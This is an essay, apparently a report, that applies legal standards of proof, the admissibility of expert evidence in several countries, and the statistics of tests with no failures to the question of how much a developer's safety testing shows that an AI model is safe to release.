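The weakness of this solution is that the seller's three accounts have a combined probability of 0.51. *Legal Probabilism* (2021), a survey in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, attributes this objection to the philosopher Rafal Urbaniak. A court may still have good reason to prefer the single most probable account, since it has to settle a dispute between two parties, but a developer deciding on a release has no such reason. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of being safe and a 5% chance of failing in each of ten ways. "The model is safe" is then ten times as probable as any one of the failures, even though the model is as likely to fail as not.

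Assessors should therefore multiply the probabilities of the steps in a safety argument. Suppose a developer's argument has five necessary steps: the tests would have revealed the dangerous ability, the testers tried hard enough, the tested version is the one on sale, the safeguards resist attack, and nobody can steal the model and remove them. If each step is 95% likely to hold and they are independent, the whole argument is 77% likely to hold. That is well below the 91% needed at L = 10, even though each step would pass on its own. To reach 99% overall, each step would need to be about 99.8% certain.

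The steps may not be independent. The chance that the whole argument holds could be as high as 95% if the same oversight would undermine all five, but it is only 75% if no two of them ever fail together. If the argument fails, the model might still be safe for some other reason, but a developer who relies on that possibility needs evidence for it. Unlike extra steps in an argument, safeguards that back each other up make failure less likely. If two independent safeguards each miss 5% of attacks, and an attacker has to get past both, only 0.25% of attacks succeed.

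### Statistics about a group

In an example loosely based on a 1945 Massachusetts case, a bus runs down Mrs. Brown, who is colour-blind and cannot say which company owned it. Blue Bus operates 80% of the buses in town and Red Bus operates the rest, so the probability that Blue Bus is responsible is 80%. Yet most people think Mrs. Brown should not win against Blue Bus on that evidence alone. Critics argue that if a high probability is not enough here, the standard of proof cannot be just a probability.

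Cheng replies by comparing how probable the evidence would be if Blue Bus had hit her with how probable it would be if another company had. Blue Bus would own 80% of the buses either way, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the figure does little to distinguish the two accounts. Eyewitness testimony does more, because a witness is more likely to report a blue bus if the bus was blue. Cheng uses the same test to explain why courts accept epidemiological studies, even though they are also statistical. A study is more likely to find extra illness if the chemical causes it. Others defend the result on the grounds that making the largest company pay for every unexplained accident would penalize it for its size and give its smaller rival little reason to drive carefully.

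Cheng's reply depends on starting the two sides at even odds, which Cheng admits makes courts ignore base rates, or how common each possibility is to begin with. In a well-known puzzle, 85% of a city's taxis are green and 15% are blue. A witness who identifies colours correctly 80% of the time says that the taxi in an accident was blue. The probability that it was blue is only 41%, because most of the city's taxis are green.

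If most models with similar training have turned out to have a dangerous ability, a release manager should count that against a new model even before testing it. A defendant should not, in fairness, start a trial at a disadvantage, but an AI model is not owed that protection. A good record among similar models should also count in the new model's favour, but it is not evidence about whatever is unusual in that model, and tests of the model itself should be able to outweigh it.

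### Missing evidence

Dale Nance, a legal scholar, argues that a high probability is not enough if the evidence is incomplete. He thinks a court should have the evidence that a conscientious investigation would produce. If Mrs. Brown never asked for the companies' timetables or looked for damage on their buses, she should lose. Some defenders of the probabilistic approach respond that missing evidence should simply lower the probability, because a party who leaves out obvious evidence may have a reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that neither answer works well when nobody could have found more evidence. If 1,000 people watched a rodeo but only 499 paid, and the organisers issued no tickets, each spectator was probably a gatecrasher, but no investigation could show which ones were.

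The developer with 520 clean answers is closer to Mrs. Brown, because it could have tried other languages or hired outside attackers. Anyone judging its claim should ask why it did not. Lowering the probability to account for the missing tests is a weak remedy, since nobody knows how much to lower it. A better rule would list the tests any competent developer would run and require their results before anyone considers the probability.

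The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen raised a related objection. If the evidence gives a claim a low probability, its opposite must have a high one, so a rumour that barely supports a claim can seem to be strong evidence against it. Similarly, weak evidence that a model is dangerous can look like strong evidence that it is safe. Using the likelihood ratio avoids this mistake. If a dangerous model is almost as likely to pass a test as a safe one, the ratio is near 1, and a pass should barely change the original estimate.

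### Choosing the better explanation

Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo reject the probabilistic account altogether. In their view, judges and jurors compare the parties' explanations instead of calculating, and accept the one that makes better sense of the evidence, an approach known as relative plausibility. Allen and Stein say a good explanation is coherent, ties different pieces of evidence together, identifies causes and covers everything the court has heard. They argue that comparing explanations matches how people naturally reason and keeps attention on what happened in the particular case. Allen adds in *On the Significance of Batting Averages and Strikeout Totals* that courts make fewer errors by choosing the more plausible story, even if that story is itself implausible.

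This is probably a better description of a jury room than Kaplan's formula. It gives much less guidance on how far ahead one explanation must be. Pardo has suggested that clear and convincing evidence requires an explanation that is clearly and convincingly better, but someone still has to decide when to require that standard. Vars (2010), in *Toward a General Theory of Standards of Proof*, argues that even the fiercest critics of the probabilistic approach would accept that how bad each outcome would be matters to that decision. A release board could use both methods by working out which explanation of the test results is best, then considering how bad each possible error would be to decide how much doubt about that explanation it can accept.

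### Where the numbers would be guesses

The cost of delay is the easier figure to estimate, since a developer knows roughly what a month without the new model would cost it in sales. But some of those sales would go to a competitor, which in Page's terms is a transfer rather than a cost to society. The public loses whatever people would have done with the model and could not do as well without it, which is harder to measure. L also depends on the length of the delay. If the alternative to release is one more week of testing, the public loses one week of benefits when the delay is needless, so L is much larger than it would be for a delay of a year.

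Estimates of the harm from an unsafe release are often little more than guesses. Page could assume 1,000 injured children because the example was imaginary, and a real drug regulator can use trials and medical records. For an AI model that might help with a biological attack, analysts would have to guess how many people would attempt one, how many would succeed because of the model and how many would die. The developer also has an incentive to choose a low figure, because it bears most of the losses from delay and perhaps little of the harm.

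In *Trial by Mathematics*, Tribe concluded that enthusiasts had greatly exaggerated how useful mathematics is in trials, and worried that precise-looking numbers would lead jurors to see their role as mechanical. The danger is at least as great when a company chooses the numbers for its own product. Vars accepts that any choice of standard is tentative because nobody can realistically obtain the data needed for a firmer one, but points out that courts and legislators have to choose anyway.

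A rough range for L may be enough to decide whether to release a model. If L is between 10 and 1,000, a model with a 20% chance of being unsafe should stay unreleased at every value in the range, and one with a 0.01% chance can be released at every value. At 2%, release is justified only if L is 49 or less, so the decision depends on where in the range L falls. A developer that estimates the risk at 2% and releases the model anyway has in effect assumed that L is at most 49, and a regulator could ask it to defend that assumption.

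## How courts test the reliability of technical evidence

A developer's estimate that its model carries a 2% risk is only as reliable as the tests behind it. In an American federal court, a judge who finds an expert's method unsound can keep the jury from hearing the result. The judge is supposed to assess whether the expert reached the conclusion reliably, not whether it is correct.

### From Frye to Daubert

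In 1922 James Frye, on trial for murder in Washington, D.C., tried to prove his innocence with a blood-pressure test, a forerunner of the polygraph. The trial judge excluded the results, and the appeals court upheld that decision in *Frye v. United States* (1923) because the technique had not gained "general acceptance" among scientists in the field. Most American courts eventually adopted this standard. It was easy to apply, but it could exclude a sound method because it was new, or admit a poor one because all its practitioners believed in it.

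The Federal Rules of Evidence took effect in 1975. Rule 702, on expert witnesses, did not mention the general acceptance test from *Frye*, and courts disagreed for years about whether that test still applied. The U.S. Supreme Court settled the question in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). The plaintiffs claimed that Bendectin, a drug for nausea in pregnancy, had caused birth defects. Their experts relied on animal studies, the drug's chemical structure and a reanalysis of published data on patients. The trial judge had excluded this testimony because scientists did not generally accept such methods as proof of causation.

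The Supreme Court unanimously rejected general acceptance as the only test. It told trial judges to act as gatekeepers and suggested five factors to consider: whether the technique can be and has been tested, whether it has been peer reviewed and published, how often it gives wrong answers, whether standards control how people carry it out, and how widely the field accepts it. Judges may consider other factors, and none is decisive. The Court recognised, for example, that a sound new theory might not have been published yet.

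Under *Frye*, a judge could rely largely on whether experts in the field accepted a method. *Daubert* requires the judge to understand the science well enough to assess it, according to the National Academies' *The Admissibility of Expert Testimony* (2025), a chapter in the fourth edition of the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, which federal judges use as a guide. Chief Justice Rehnquist, who dissented on this point, feared that judges would have to become "amateur scientists". Some states, including New York and Illinois, still use versions of *Frye*, so a federal court may accept a method that a state court in the same city rejects.

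The Bendectin plaintiffs also lost under the new test when their case returned to the appeals court. The judges noted that the experts had done their research for the lawsuit, without peer review, and had not explained their methods. The experts had offered only their qualifications, their conclusions and "their assurances of reliability". The court gave more credit to research done independently of a lawsuit, because such work normally has to satisfy funders and colleagues. An expert without such research can still testify, but must point to some other objective support. In 2017 the same appeals court held that a trial judge had put too much weight on the lack of independent, published research, especially since few people publish studies of rare diseases.

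### Conclusions that go beyond the data

Robert Joiner, an electrician in Georgia, worked with transformer fluid contaminated by PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals. He developed lung cancer and sued the manufacturers. He had smoked for years, so his experts argued that PCBs had promoted the cancer. They cited a study in which infant mice developed tumours after being injected with huge doses. Joiner was an adult with much lower exposure and a different kind of cancer. The experts also cited studies of exposed workers, but in one of those studies the researchers had declined to blame PCBs for the extra deaths they found.

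In *General Electric Co. v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the experts' testimony. A judge does not have to admit an opinion that is connected to the data only by the expert's word, and may find "too great an analytical gap" between the two. The mouse study could have been excellent research and still have been weak evidence about Joiner's case.

*Joiner* also held that appeals courts should reverse these rulings only for an abuse of discretion, whether the trial judge admitted or excluded the expert's testimony. Two judges can therefore reach opposite decisions about the same method, and an appeals court may uphold both. A company that persuades one court to admit its test results cannot assume that another court will admit them.

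*Daubert* concerned scientific testimony, and it was unclear whether the same duty to check reliability applied to engineers and other technical experts. In *Kumho Tire Co. v. Carmichael* (1999), the Court held that judges must check the reliability of all expert testimony. The case arose from a fatal accident in which a minivan's tyre failed. The Carmichael family's expert examined the tyre by sight and touch. He applied a rule that if a tyre showed fewer than two of four signs of misuse, a defect had probably caused the failure. The tyre was old, bald in places and had badly repaired punctures, and there was no evidence that other experts used his rule. The Court held that the trial judge had been entitled to exclude his opinion.

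The Court asked whether an expert brings to court the same "intellectual rigor" as people in that field bring to their ordinary work, and it let judges choose which of the *Daubert* factors fit. It did not say that engineers must run controlled experiments. It accepted that inspecting a tyre can reveal useful information, but it doubted that this expert's approach could show why this tyre had failed. A court would likewise ask whether a professional AI tester's approach could support the particular conclusion they wanted to draw.

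### The 2023 amendment

Even after these rulings, many judges let questionable experts testify and left the jury to weigh the problems with their testimony. The Supreme Court had partly encouraged this in *Daubert* by saying that cross-examination is the proper way to attack "shaky but admissible evidence". The Court meant evidence that had already passed the judge's test, but some courts took the phrase as a reason to admit shaky evidence. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the judges and lawyers who draft changes to the federal rules, cites this confusion as a reason for the 2023 amendment to Rule 702.

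Under the amended rule, the party offering an expert must show that it is more likely than not that:

- the expert's knowledge will help the judge or jury
- the testimony is based on sufficient facts or data
- it comes from reliable principles and methods
- the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

The expert must also be qualified. The last requirement lets a judge stop an expert from claiming more than a good method can support. In its official note on the amendment, the committee advised forensic experts not to claim absolute certainty if their method is subjective and might produce errors.

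Judges decide whether to admit an expert on the preponderance of the evidence, even in a criminal trial. A judge who thinks a method is 60% likely to be reliable should let the jury hear about it, but the prosecution must still prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. The judge may also admit experts who disagree, since both opinions can rest on sound methods. A court that admits an expert's evidence that a model is safe would therefore be only weakly endorsing that claim.

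The rule also depends on the opponent to object, because a judge need not make these findings if nobody does. According to the National Academies, judges in practice consider more than the original five factors. In a lawsuit over a data breach at the hotel company Marriott, the court's list included whether the expert had accounted for obvious alternative explanations and had been as careful as in ordinary professional work. An opponent who cannot afford an expert may not notice a failure on either point.

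The Committee on Rules of Practice and Procedure (2026), which oversees the drafting committees, unanimously approved a proposed amendment that would write the preponderance standard into Rule 104(a), the general rule on preliminary questions about evidence. The Supreme Court adopted that standard in 1987. The rule-makers were due to seek comments on the amendment in August 2026.

### England, Canada and Germany

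English judges do less screening in civil cases, partly because they nearly always decide those cases without a jury. But a party needs the court's permission to use an expert, the expert's duty to the court overrides any duty to the client, and the judge can order both sides to share a single expert. An expert's method still needs some foundation. In *Kennedy v Cordia* (2016), a Scottish case about a home carer who slipped on ice, the UK Supreme Court asked whether "a reliable body of knowledge or experience" supported a safety specialist's evidence, and decided that he could testify.

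Criminal trials in England have juries, and in 2011 the Law Commission, the official adviser on law reform, recommended a statute that would admit expert opinion only if it was sufficiently reliable. The government declined to legislate, but in 2014 the courts' practice directions adopted many of the commission's factors for judging reliability, including the quality of the data, the margin of uncertainty and whether other specialists had reviewed the work. English criminal judges now have a list much like *Daubert*'s, but no statute puts the same burden on the party offering the evidence.

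Canada's approach is closer to that of the United States. *R v Mohan* (1994) requires expert evidence to be relevant, necessary, not barred by any other rule of evidence, and given by a qualified expert. Since *White Burgess* (2015), judges have also weighed the evidence's benefits against its risks, and have excluded experts who are unable or unwilling to be impartial. In *R v J.-L.J.* (2000), the Supreme Court of Canada applied the *Daubert* factors to a test of sexual response that a psychiatrist had used to argue that the accused did not fit the profile of the offender. Clinicians had long found the test useful for following a patient's treatment, but the Court thought this did not make it reliable enough for deciding whether someone had committed a crime.

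In Germany the court normally chooses the expert, tells the expert what to investigate and can order a second report. Either side may object that the expert is biased. The parties can submit reports from specialists they have hired, but a court treats these mainly as part of the hiring party's argument. Judges weigh the appointed expert's report like any other evidence and do not have to accept its conclusions. Having the court choose the expert largely avoids two paid experts contradicting each other, but a mistake by that expert can decide the case if neither the judge nor the parties know enough to spot it.

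German judges set standards for methods. In 1998 the Federal Court of Justice called the usual polygraph test wholly unsuitable as evidence. The following year it ruled that psychologists who assess whether a witness is telling the truth must start by assuming that the statement is untrue, and may abandon that assumption only when it no longer fits their findings. A safety evaluator could apply the same rule, starting from the assumption that the model is dangerous.

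### What happened when scientists measured accepted methods

American courts have admitted fingerprint evidence since 1911, and for most of that time nobody had measured how often examiners were wrong. In 2004 three FBI examiners wrongly matched a print from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, and an independent examiner appointed by the court agreed with them.

In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) reviewed fingerprint analysis and several similar techniques in *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts*. PCAST asked first for "foundational validity", meaning that experiments have shown the method is repeatable, reproducible and accurate, with error rates measured under conditions like those of its intended use. It then asked for validity as applied, meaning that the particular examiner could use the method properly and did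 so.

Fingerprint comparison depends on the examiner's judgement, so PCAST wanted black-box studies, in which researchers give many examiners pairs of prints from known sources and record their answers, without examining how they reached them. The researchers know the sources, but the examiners don't. PCAST found two suitable studies. The FBI and the contractor Noblis tested 169 examiners on a pool of 744 pairs, and the Miami-Dade police tested 109 examiners with 80 prints of the kind found at crime scenes. PCAST excluded inconclusive answers and calculated how often examiners declared a match between prints from different people.

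| Study | False matches | Estimated rate | Upper limit (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI and Noblis, 2011 | 6 of 3,628 | 1 in 604 | 1 in 306 |
| Miami-Dade, 2014 | 42 of 995 | 1 in 24 | 1 in 18 |
| Miami-Dade, without probable clerical errors | 7 of 960 | 1 in 137 | 1 in 73 |

PCAST concluded that fingerprint comparison was valid, but with an error rate higher than many jurors would expect. It also concluded that firearms comparison still fell short of validity because only one suitable study had tested it, and that bite-mark comparison was far from valid.

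The FBI objected that PCAST had invented its own criteria for validity. In a longer reply in 2021, the Justice Department rejected the idea that only multiple black-box studies can validate a method or measure its errors. Practitioners also argued that the error rates overstate the risk in real cases, where a second examiner checks the first. The FBI study partly supports them, because no two examiners made the same false match. But in practice the second examiner often knows the first one's answer, as happened in the Mayfield case.

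The error rate also depends on how difficult the samples are. Koehler and Liu, in *Fingerprint error rate on close non-matches* (2021), gave examiners in China two pairs of prints from different people, chosen because they looked alike. The false match rate was 15.9% for the first pair and 28.1% for the second. In a larger American study published in 2025, Hicklin and colleagues drew pairs from database searches and found false matches in only 0.2% of comparisons between different people's prints. One of the 156 examiners made most of those errors, so even a low average rate is a poor guide to a particular examiner's accuracy.

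Error rates also depend on how researchers count inconclusive answers. In the Ames Laboratory firearms study that PCAST relied on, examiners compared 2,178 sets of cartridge cases that came from different guns. They correctly ruled out a match 1,421 times, wrongly declared one 22 times and answered "inconclusive" 735 times. The error rate is 1.0% if inconclusive answers count as correct, 1.5% if they are left out, and 35% if they count as errors. Examiners reply that "inconclusive" is the right answer when the marks are too poor to judge. That may be true of many of the 735, but a method that often gives no answer is less useful than a 1% error rate suggests.

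Most courts continued to admit fingerprint and firearms evidence after 2016, though some limited what experts could say. In *Abruquah v. State* (2023), Maryland's highest court held that a firearms examiner should not have testified without qualification that bullets came from the defendant's gun. The research could support testimony that the marks on the bullets were consistent with that gun. The court called the difference between the two statements an "analytical gap", a term from *Joiner*.

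### The Post Office and its computer

Since 1999, courts in England have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless someone produces evidence that it was not. This presumption helped prosecutors avoid having to prove that an accounting system worked. Previously, a 1984 law required anyone relying on a computer record in a criminal trial to show that the computer was operating properly. The Law Commission thought this requirement served little purpose, and Parliament repealed it.

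The Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu, in its branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office often charged the subpostmaster who ran it with theft or false accounting. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that involved Horizon evidence, and the Post Office itself brought most of those cases. Subpostmasters who blamed the software had to find evidence of a fault, but the error records belonged to the Post Office and Fujitsu.

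Seema Misra, who ran a Post Office branch in Surrey, challenged Horizon at her trial in 2010. She had an expert, but the Post Office resisted her requests for the records he needed to test the system properly. The jury convicted her of stealing about £74,000, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant.

In 2019, ruling on a civil claim by more than 500 subpostmasters, the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls and that its earliest version was "not remotely robust". The Court of Appeal overturned Misra's conviction and 38 others in 2021. It found that the Post Office had in effect tried to reverse the burden of proof by treating each shortfall as a real loss and leaving the accused to prove otherwise. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute in 2024.

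The presumption was one of several causes. The Court of Appeal put most weight on the Post Office's failure to investigate Horizon properly and disclose what it knew. Many subpostmasters had also pleaded guilty under pressure. Abolishing the presumption would not have helped subpostmasters much if the Post Office could still have withheld the records. *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2021), by Paul Marshall and other lawyers and computer scientists, therefore proposed that anyone relying on computer evidence should first disclose the system's known bugs, security standards, audits and changes.

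The statute that quashed the convictions did not change the presumption. In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for views on changing it, focusing on evidence that software generates rather than ordinary digital material such as text messages and photographs. The presumption was still the law when the consultation closed in April 2025.

### Evidence from AI and evidence about AI

AI can be the source of evidence, as when a police officer testifies that a facial recognition program picked out the defendant. It can also be the subject, as when an expert reports how often a model gave harmful answers. Nearly all the evidence behind a safety claim is about AI, and Rule 702 already applies when an expert presents it. But evidence about AI can also depend on evidence produced by AI. If a second model judged whether the 520 answers were harmful, an expert who relies on its judgements would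 have to show that they are reliable too.

AI-generated evidence raises different problems depending on whether its origin is acknowledged. If a party presents a deepfake as a genuine recording, the problem is authenticity. The party usually needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the recording is what it appears to be. Under a working draft of a new Rule 901(c), an opponent who produced evidence of AI fabrication could make that party prove that the recording was more likely than not authentic. The rule-makers have not adopted the draft, partly because such disputes are still rare. In a survey of federal judges reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026), only 15 of 931 had faced one.

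If a party openly presents a program's conclusion, the problem is reliability. Rule 702 covers an expert who uses the program, but may not cover a technician who runs it without knowing how it works. According to legal scholar Jeffrey Bellin's abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), no rule directly stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit.

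### Proposed Rule 707

The Advisory Committee drafted Rule 707 to close this gap. The version it published in August 2025 covered "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert witness, if Rule 702 would have applied to the same evidence from a witness. A court could admit it only if it met the four requirements of Rule 702. The draft exempted "simple scientific instruments"; the law firm Proskauer gives thermometers and scales as examples. The committee had voted 8–1 for publication. The Justice Department dissented because it believed that Rule 702 already covered such evidence and that the new rule addressed a speculative problem.

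Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) pointed out that the phrase literally covers a computer printout. The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, worried about location data and surveillance footage that courts already admit routinely. Others feared that the rule would favour parties who could afford technical experts. A submission to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules for its January 2026 hearing objected to borrowing language written for human experts and called for standards designed for machines.

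The Washington Legal Foundation argued that the rule would probably encourage parties to offer unreliable AI output. The law professor Andrea Roth replied that "the status quo already allows" AI evidence without an expert, as Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports. Roth's argument is stronger if courts would otherwise apply no reliability test at all. But even under the rule, an opponent with no expert to cross-examine would need another way to challenge the output at trial, a problem that Lawyers for Civil Justice raises in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*.

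The committee revised the draft in May 2026. It replaced "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence", defined as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. The party offering the evidence would have to:

- prove that it met the same four requirements as expert testimony
- ordinarily provide an expert to explain how the system produced it, although a court could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances
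- give the other side reasonable notice.

The rule would not apply to facts that a court can accept without proof because nobody could reasonably dispute them.

Under the note accompanying the rule, judges should ask whether the training data represents the people in the case, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, and whether independent evaluators and the opposing party can get access to it. If nobody can explain how the system reached its answer, the court should usually exclude the evidence, but validation studies that show a low error rate could overcome this objection. The committee would thus accept measured accuracy in place of a full explanation of the system's reasoning, which is roughly the standard PCAST wanted for fingerprint examiners.

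On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to seek public comment on the new draft yet because it wanted to hear from AI specialists first, including on whether any rule was necessary. It reported this to its parent committee in June. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that a rule in any form was more than three years from taking effect. In September the parent committee listed Rule 707 as still under consideration.

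The specialists met the committee in Boston on 15 October. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a panel on deepfakes at which Shira Anderson, a lawyer at OpenAI, said she did not expect any scientific method to be able to detect AI images in future. Rule 707 remains a proposal, and its prospects look poor. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project.

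Bellin proposes extending the hearsay rule instead. Witnesses generally cannot prove a claim by repeating what another person told them, and Bellin would apply the same restriction, with its many exceptions, to AI output. The Advisory Committee doubts that the existing hearsay rule fits, because its remedy is to bring the speaker to court for cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine a program. Bellin's reform would at least stop the police officer from casually quoting ChatGPT, but judges would still need a way to decide which AI systems should qualify for an exception.

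Ontario may have rules sooner. Its Civil Rules Committee has sent the attorney general draft rules that would let a judge require a party to identify the AI system it used, the training data and the prompts, and to show that the output is valid and reliable. Wilbur (2026), in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*, reports that the draft also presumes AI-generated material inadmissible if a party did not disclose it and a court has identified it. Parties could still withhold their prompts, which may reveal their legal strategy. But Justice Peter Lauwers, who chairs the committee, warns that a court might then refuse the evidence, because a slanted question can distort the answer.

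## What a test with no failures can prove

A judge who admits the developer's 520 clean answers as evidence decides only that the jury may hear about them. How much the answers prove depends partly on arithmetic that medical researchers worked out decades ago for operations and drugs that had not yet harmed anyone.

### From no failures to an upper limit

Suppose the model answers a proportion p of the prompts in a category harmfully, and the developer picked its test prompts independently and at random from that category. Each answer has a 1 − p chance of being harmless, so the chance that all n answers are harmless is (1 − p)^n. The higher p is, the less likely a clean run becomes. To find an upper limit with 95% confidence, set that chance at 5%:

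(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Then take the natural logarithm of both sides. The logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so n × p is about 3, or

p ≈ 3 ÷ n.

This is the rule of three, which gives a limit of 0.577% for 520 prompts. Solving the equation exactly gives 1 − 0.05^(1/520), which is 0.574%, or one harmful answer in 174. Kaur reports the same figure. A reader who wants more confidence can replace 0.05 with a smaller number, as *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* suggests for small medical trials. At 99% confidence, the limit rises to 0.88%, or one in 113.

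Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to fellow surgeons, some of whom were claiming zero deaths or even zero complications from keyhole operations. Drug companies use it too, because regulators want an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that never appeared in trials. The limit is not an estimate of the risk, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is, especially if the trial was small.

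The 95% describes the method, not this particular model. If the harm rate were above 0.574%, fewer than 5% of such tests would find no harmful answers. That doesn't mean the rate has a 95% chance of being below 0.574%, because that chance also depends on how likely each rate seemed before the test. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that even supposedly neutral starting assumptions can lead to conflicting conclusions. Here, treating every harm rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely before the test leaves a 0.19% chance that the next answer is harmful. The Jeffreys prior, a common alternative that gives extra weight to rates near 0% and 100%, leaves about 0.10%. The paper therefore recommends using whatever is already known, and cautions that a deliberately conservative limit can backfire in later calculations. For example, a release board that used 0.574% as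 its best estimate would probably overstate the expected harm.

### How often an unsafe model would pass

The same formula gives the chance that a model with a known harm rate would pass. The largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100 items.

| True harm rate | Chance of passing 520 prompts | Chance of passing 2,100 | Chance of passing 10,000 | Prompts needed to cut the chance below 5% |
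|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 29,956 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 299,572 |

The developer's test is good at catching a model that gives harmful answers 1% of the time, but it is close to useless at catching one that gives them 0.01% of the time. A model with the lower rate would pass the test 19 times out of 20. That rate could still matter, because a million prompts in this category would produce about 100 harmful answers.

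Comparing two models' harm rates takes more data than setting an upper limit on one model's rate. Suppose a developer claims that its new model has a harm rate of 0.5%, down from 1% for the old one. The developer would need about 3,679 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement. With 520 prompts each, the chance is 22.6%, according to Kaur.

### How far a clean result should shift belief

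A pass is evidence of safety only to the extent that safe models pass more often than unsafe ones. Let b be the harm rate of an unsafe model and a the rate of an acceptable one. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is then

((1 − a) ÷ (1 − b))^n.

Kaur sets a at half of b, reasoning that safety reports most often claim a 50% reduction. If b is 0.1% and a is 0.05%, the ratio for 520 clean answers is 1.3, so the odds that the model is acceptable barely improve. (Kaur inverts the ratio and writes it as 0.77.) If b is 1% and a is 0.5%, the same 520 answers give a ratio of 13.7, which is substantial evidence.

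| Harm rate of an unsafe model | Harm rate of an acceptable model | Likelihood ratio of 520 clean answers | Clean answers needed for a tenfold shift | Clean answers needed for a hundredfold shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 13.7 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 1.3 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 0.005% | 1.03 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 0.0005% | 1.003 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

Under the threshold formula, a test must shift the odds by a factor of L times the prior odds that the model is unsafe, where L is the relative harm of an unsafe release. If L is 100 and the prior odds are even, that factor is 100. With the same L and the 10% prior chance from the earlier example, a factor of about 11 is enough. Reaching it takes 478 clean answers when the failure rates are 1% and 0.5%, and the developer has that many. It takes 4,813 at a tenth of those rates and 48,156 at a hundredth.

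The number of tests required depends far more on how rare the harm is than on the cost, L. At even odds and a 1% harm rate, raising L from 100 to 1,000 increases the requirement from 915 clean answers to 1,372. Making the harm ten times rarer multiplies the requirement by ten. Kaur suggests 100,000 independent prompts as a practical ceiling. That many clean answers cannot double the odds that a model is safe if an unsafe model's harm rate would be below about 0.0014%, or one in 72,000. Kaur argues that developers should use other kinds of evidence for any category of harm that might be this rare. Kaur does not claim that help with weapons is this rare, because nobody has measured it well.

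These sample sizes depend heavily on which two rates the tester compares. For an unsafe rate of 0.1%, a tenfold shift takes 4,602 clean answers if an acceptable model's rate is 0.05%. It takes 2,302 if an acceptable model never gives a harmful answer, and about 23,000 if its rate is 0.09%. The rates are also assumptions. Kaur took them from the few published estimates, and a stricter grader raises them by counting more answers as harmful. A developer who could choose the pair after seeing the results could make almost any test look adequate, so developers should have to commit to a pair beforehand and defend their choice.

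### Prompts that resemble each other

All these calculations assume 520 independent prompts. Test authors often write a few templates and vary the wording, and a model that refuses one version of a request will probably refuse the others. The usual correction is the design effect, which the statistician Leslie Kish developed for surveys:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of prompts in each family and ρ is the correlation within families. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines ρ as the share of the total variation that lies between groups. Dividing the total number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

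Suppose the 520 prompts consist of 20 templates with 26 versions each, and ρ is 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 25 × 0.1 = 3.5, so the prompts provide about as much information as 149 independent ones, and the upper limit on the harm rate rises from 0.57% to about 2%. Kaur calls this adjustment a rough shortcut and prefers a beta-binomial model, which lets the harm rate vary by template. With the same templates and correlation, that model gives a limit of about 1.2%, still twice the original. In the worst case, all versions of a template always get the same result, so the developer has only 20 independent observations and the limit is 14%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences that adjusts for any degree of correlation between these extremes.

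Published tests contain this kind of overlap. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities, checked its set of 200 harm-related queries for near-duplicates. The near-duplicates all came from one source, whose 66 queries formed only 28 distinct groups. That left 162 distinct queries in the whole set, a mild loss. Asking the same question many times can reduce the effective sample size much more. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name in their answers, the correlation among 20 answers to the same prompt was 0.258. This gave a design effect of 5.9, so 2,400 answers provided about as much information as 407 independent ones.

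Developers can also be unclear about what they are counting. Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reported that 4 of 328 prompts produced an answer judged worse than a fixed refusal. But Anthropic sampled five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were harmful. As Kaur points out, users receive answers, so the rate that matters to them is the share of answers that are harmful, which cannot be calculated from the card.

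### Real users and repeated attempts

A clean result also establishes no upper limit on harm in actual use unless the test prompts resemble what people will send. Kaur compared two public test sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 messages from real chatbot users. The test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real messages. This is limited evidence against the tests, because their prompts imitate attackers and most of the users were ordinary people. Checking whether the prompts resemble real attacks would take a large collection of such attacks, and Kaur knows of no public one.

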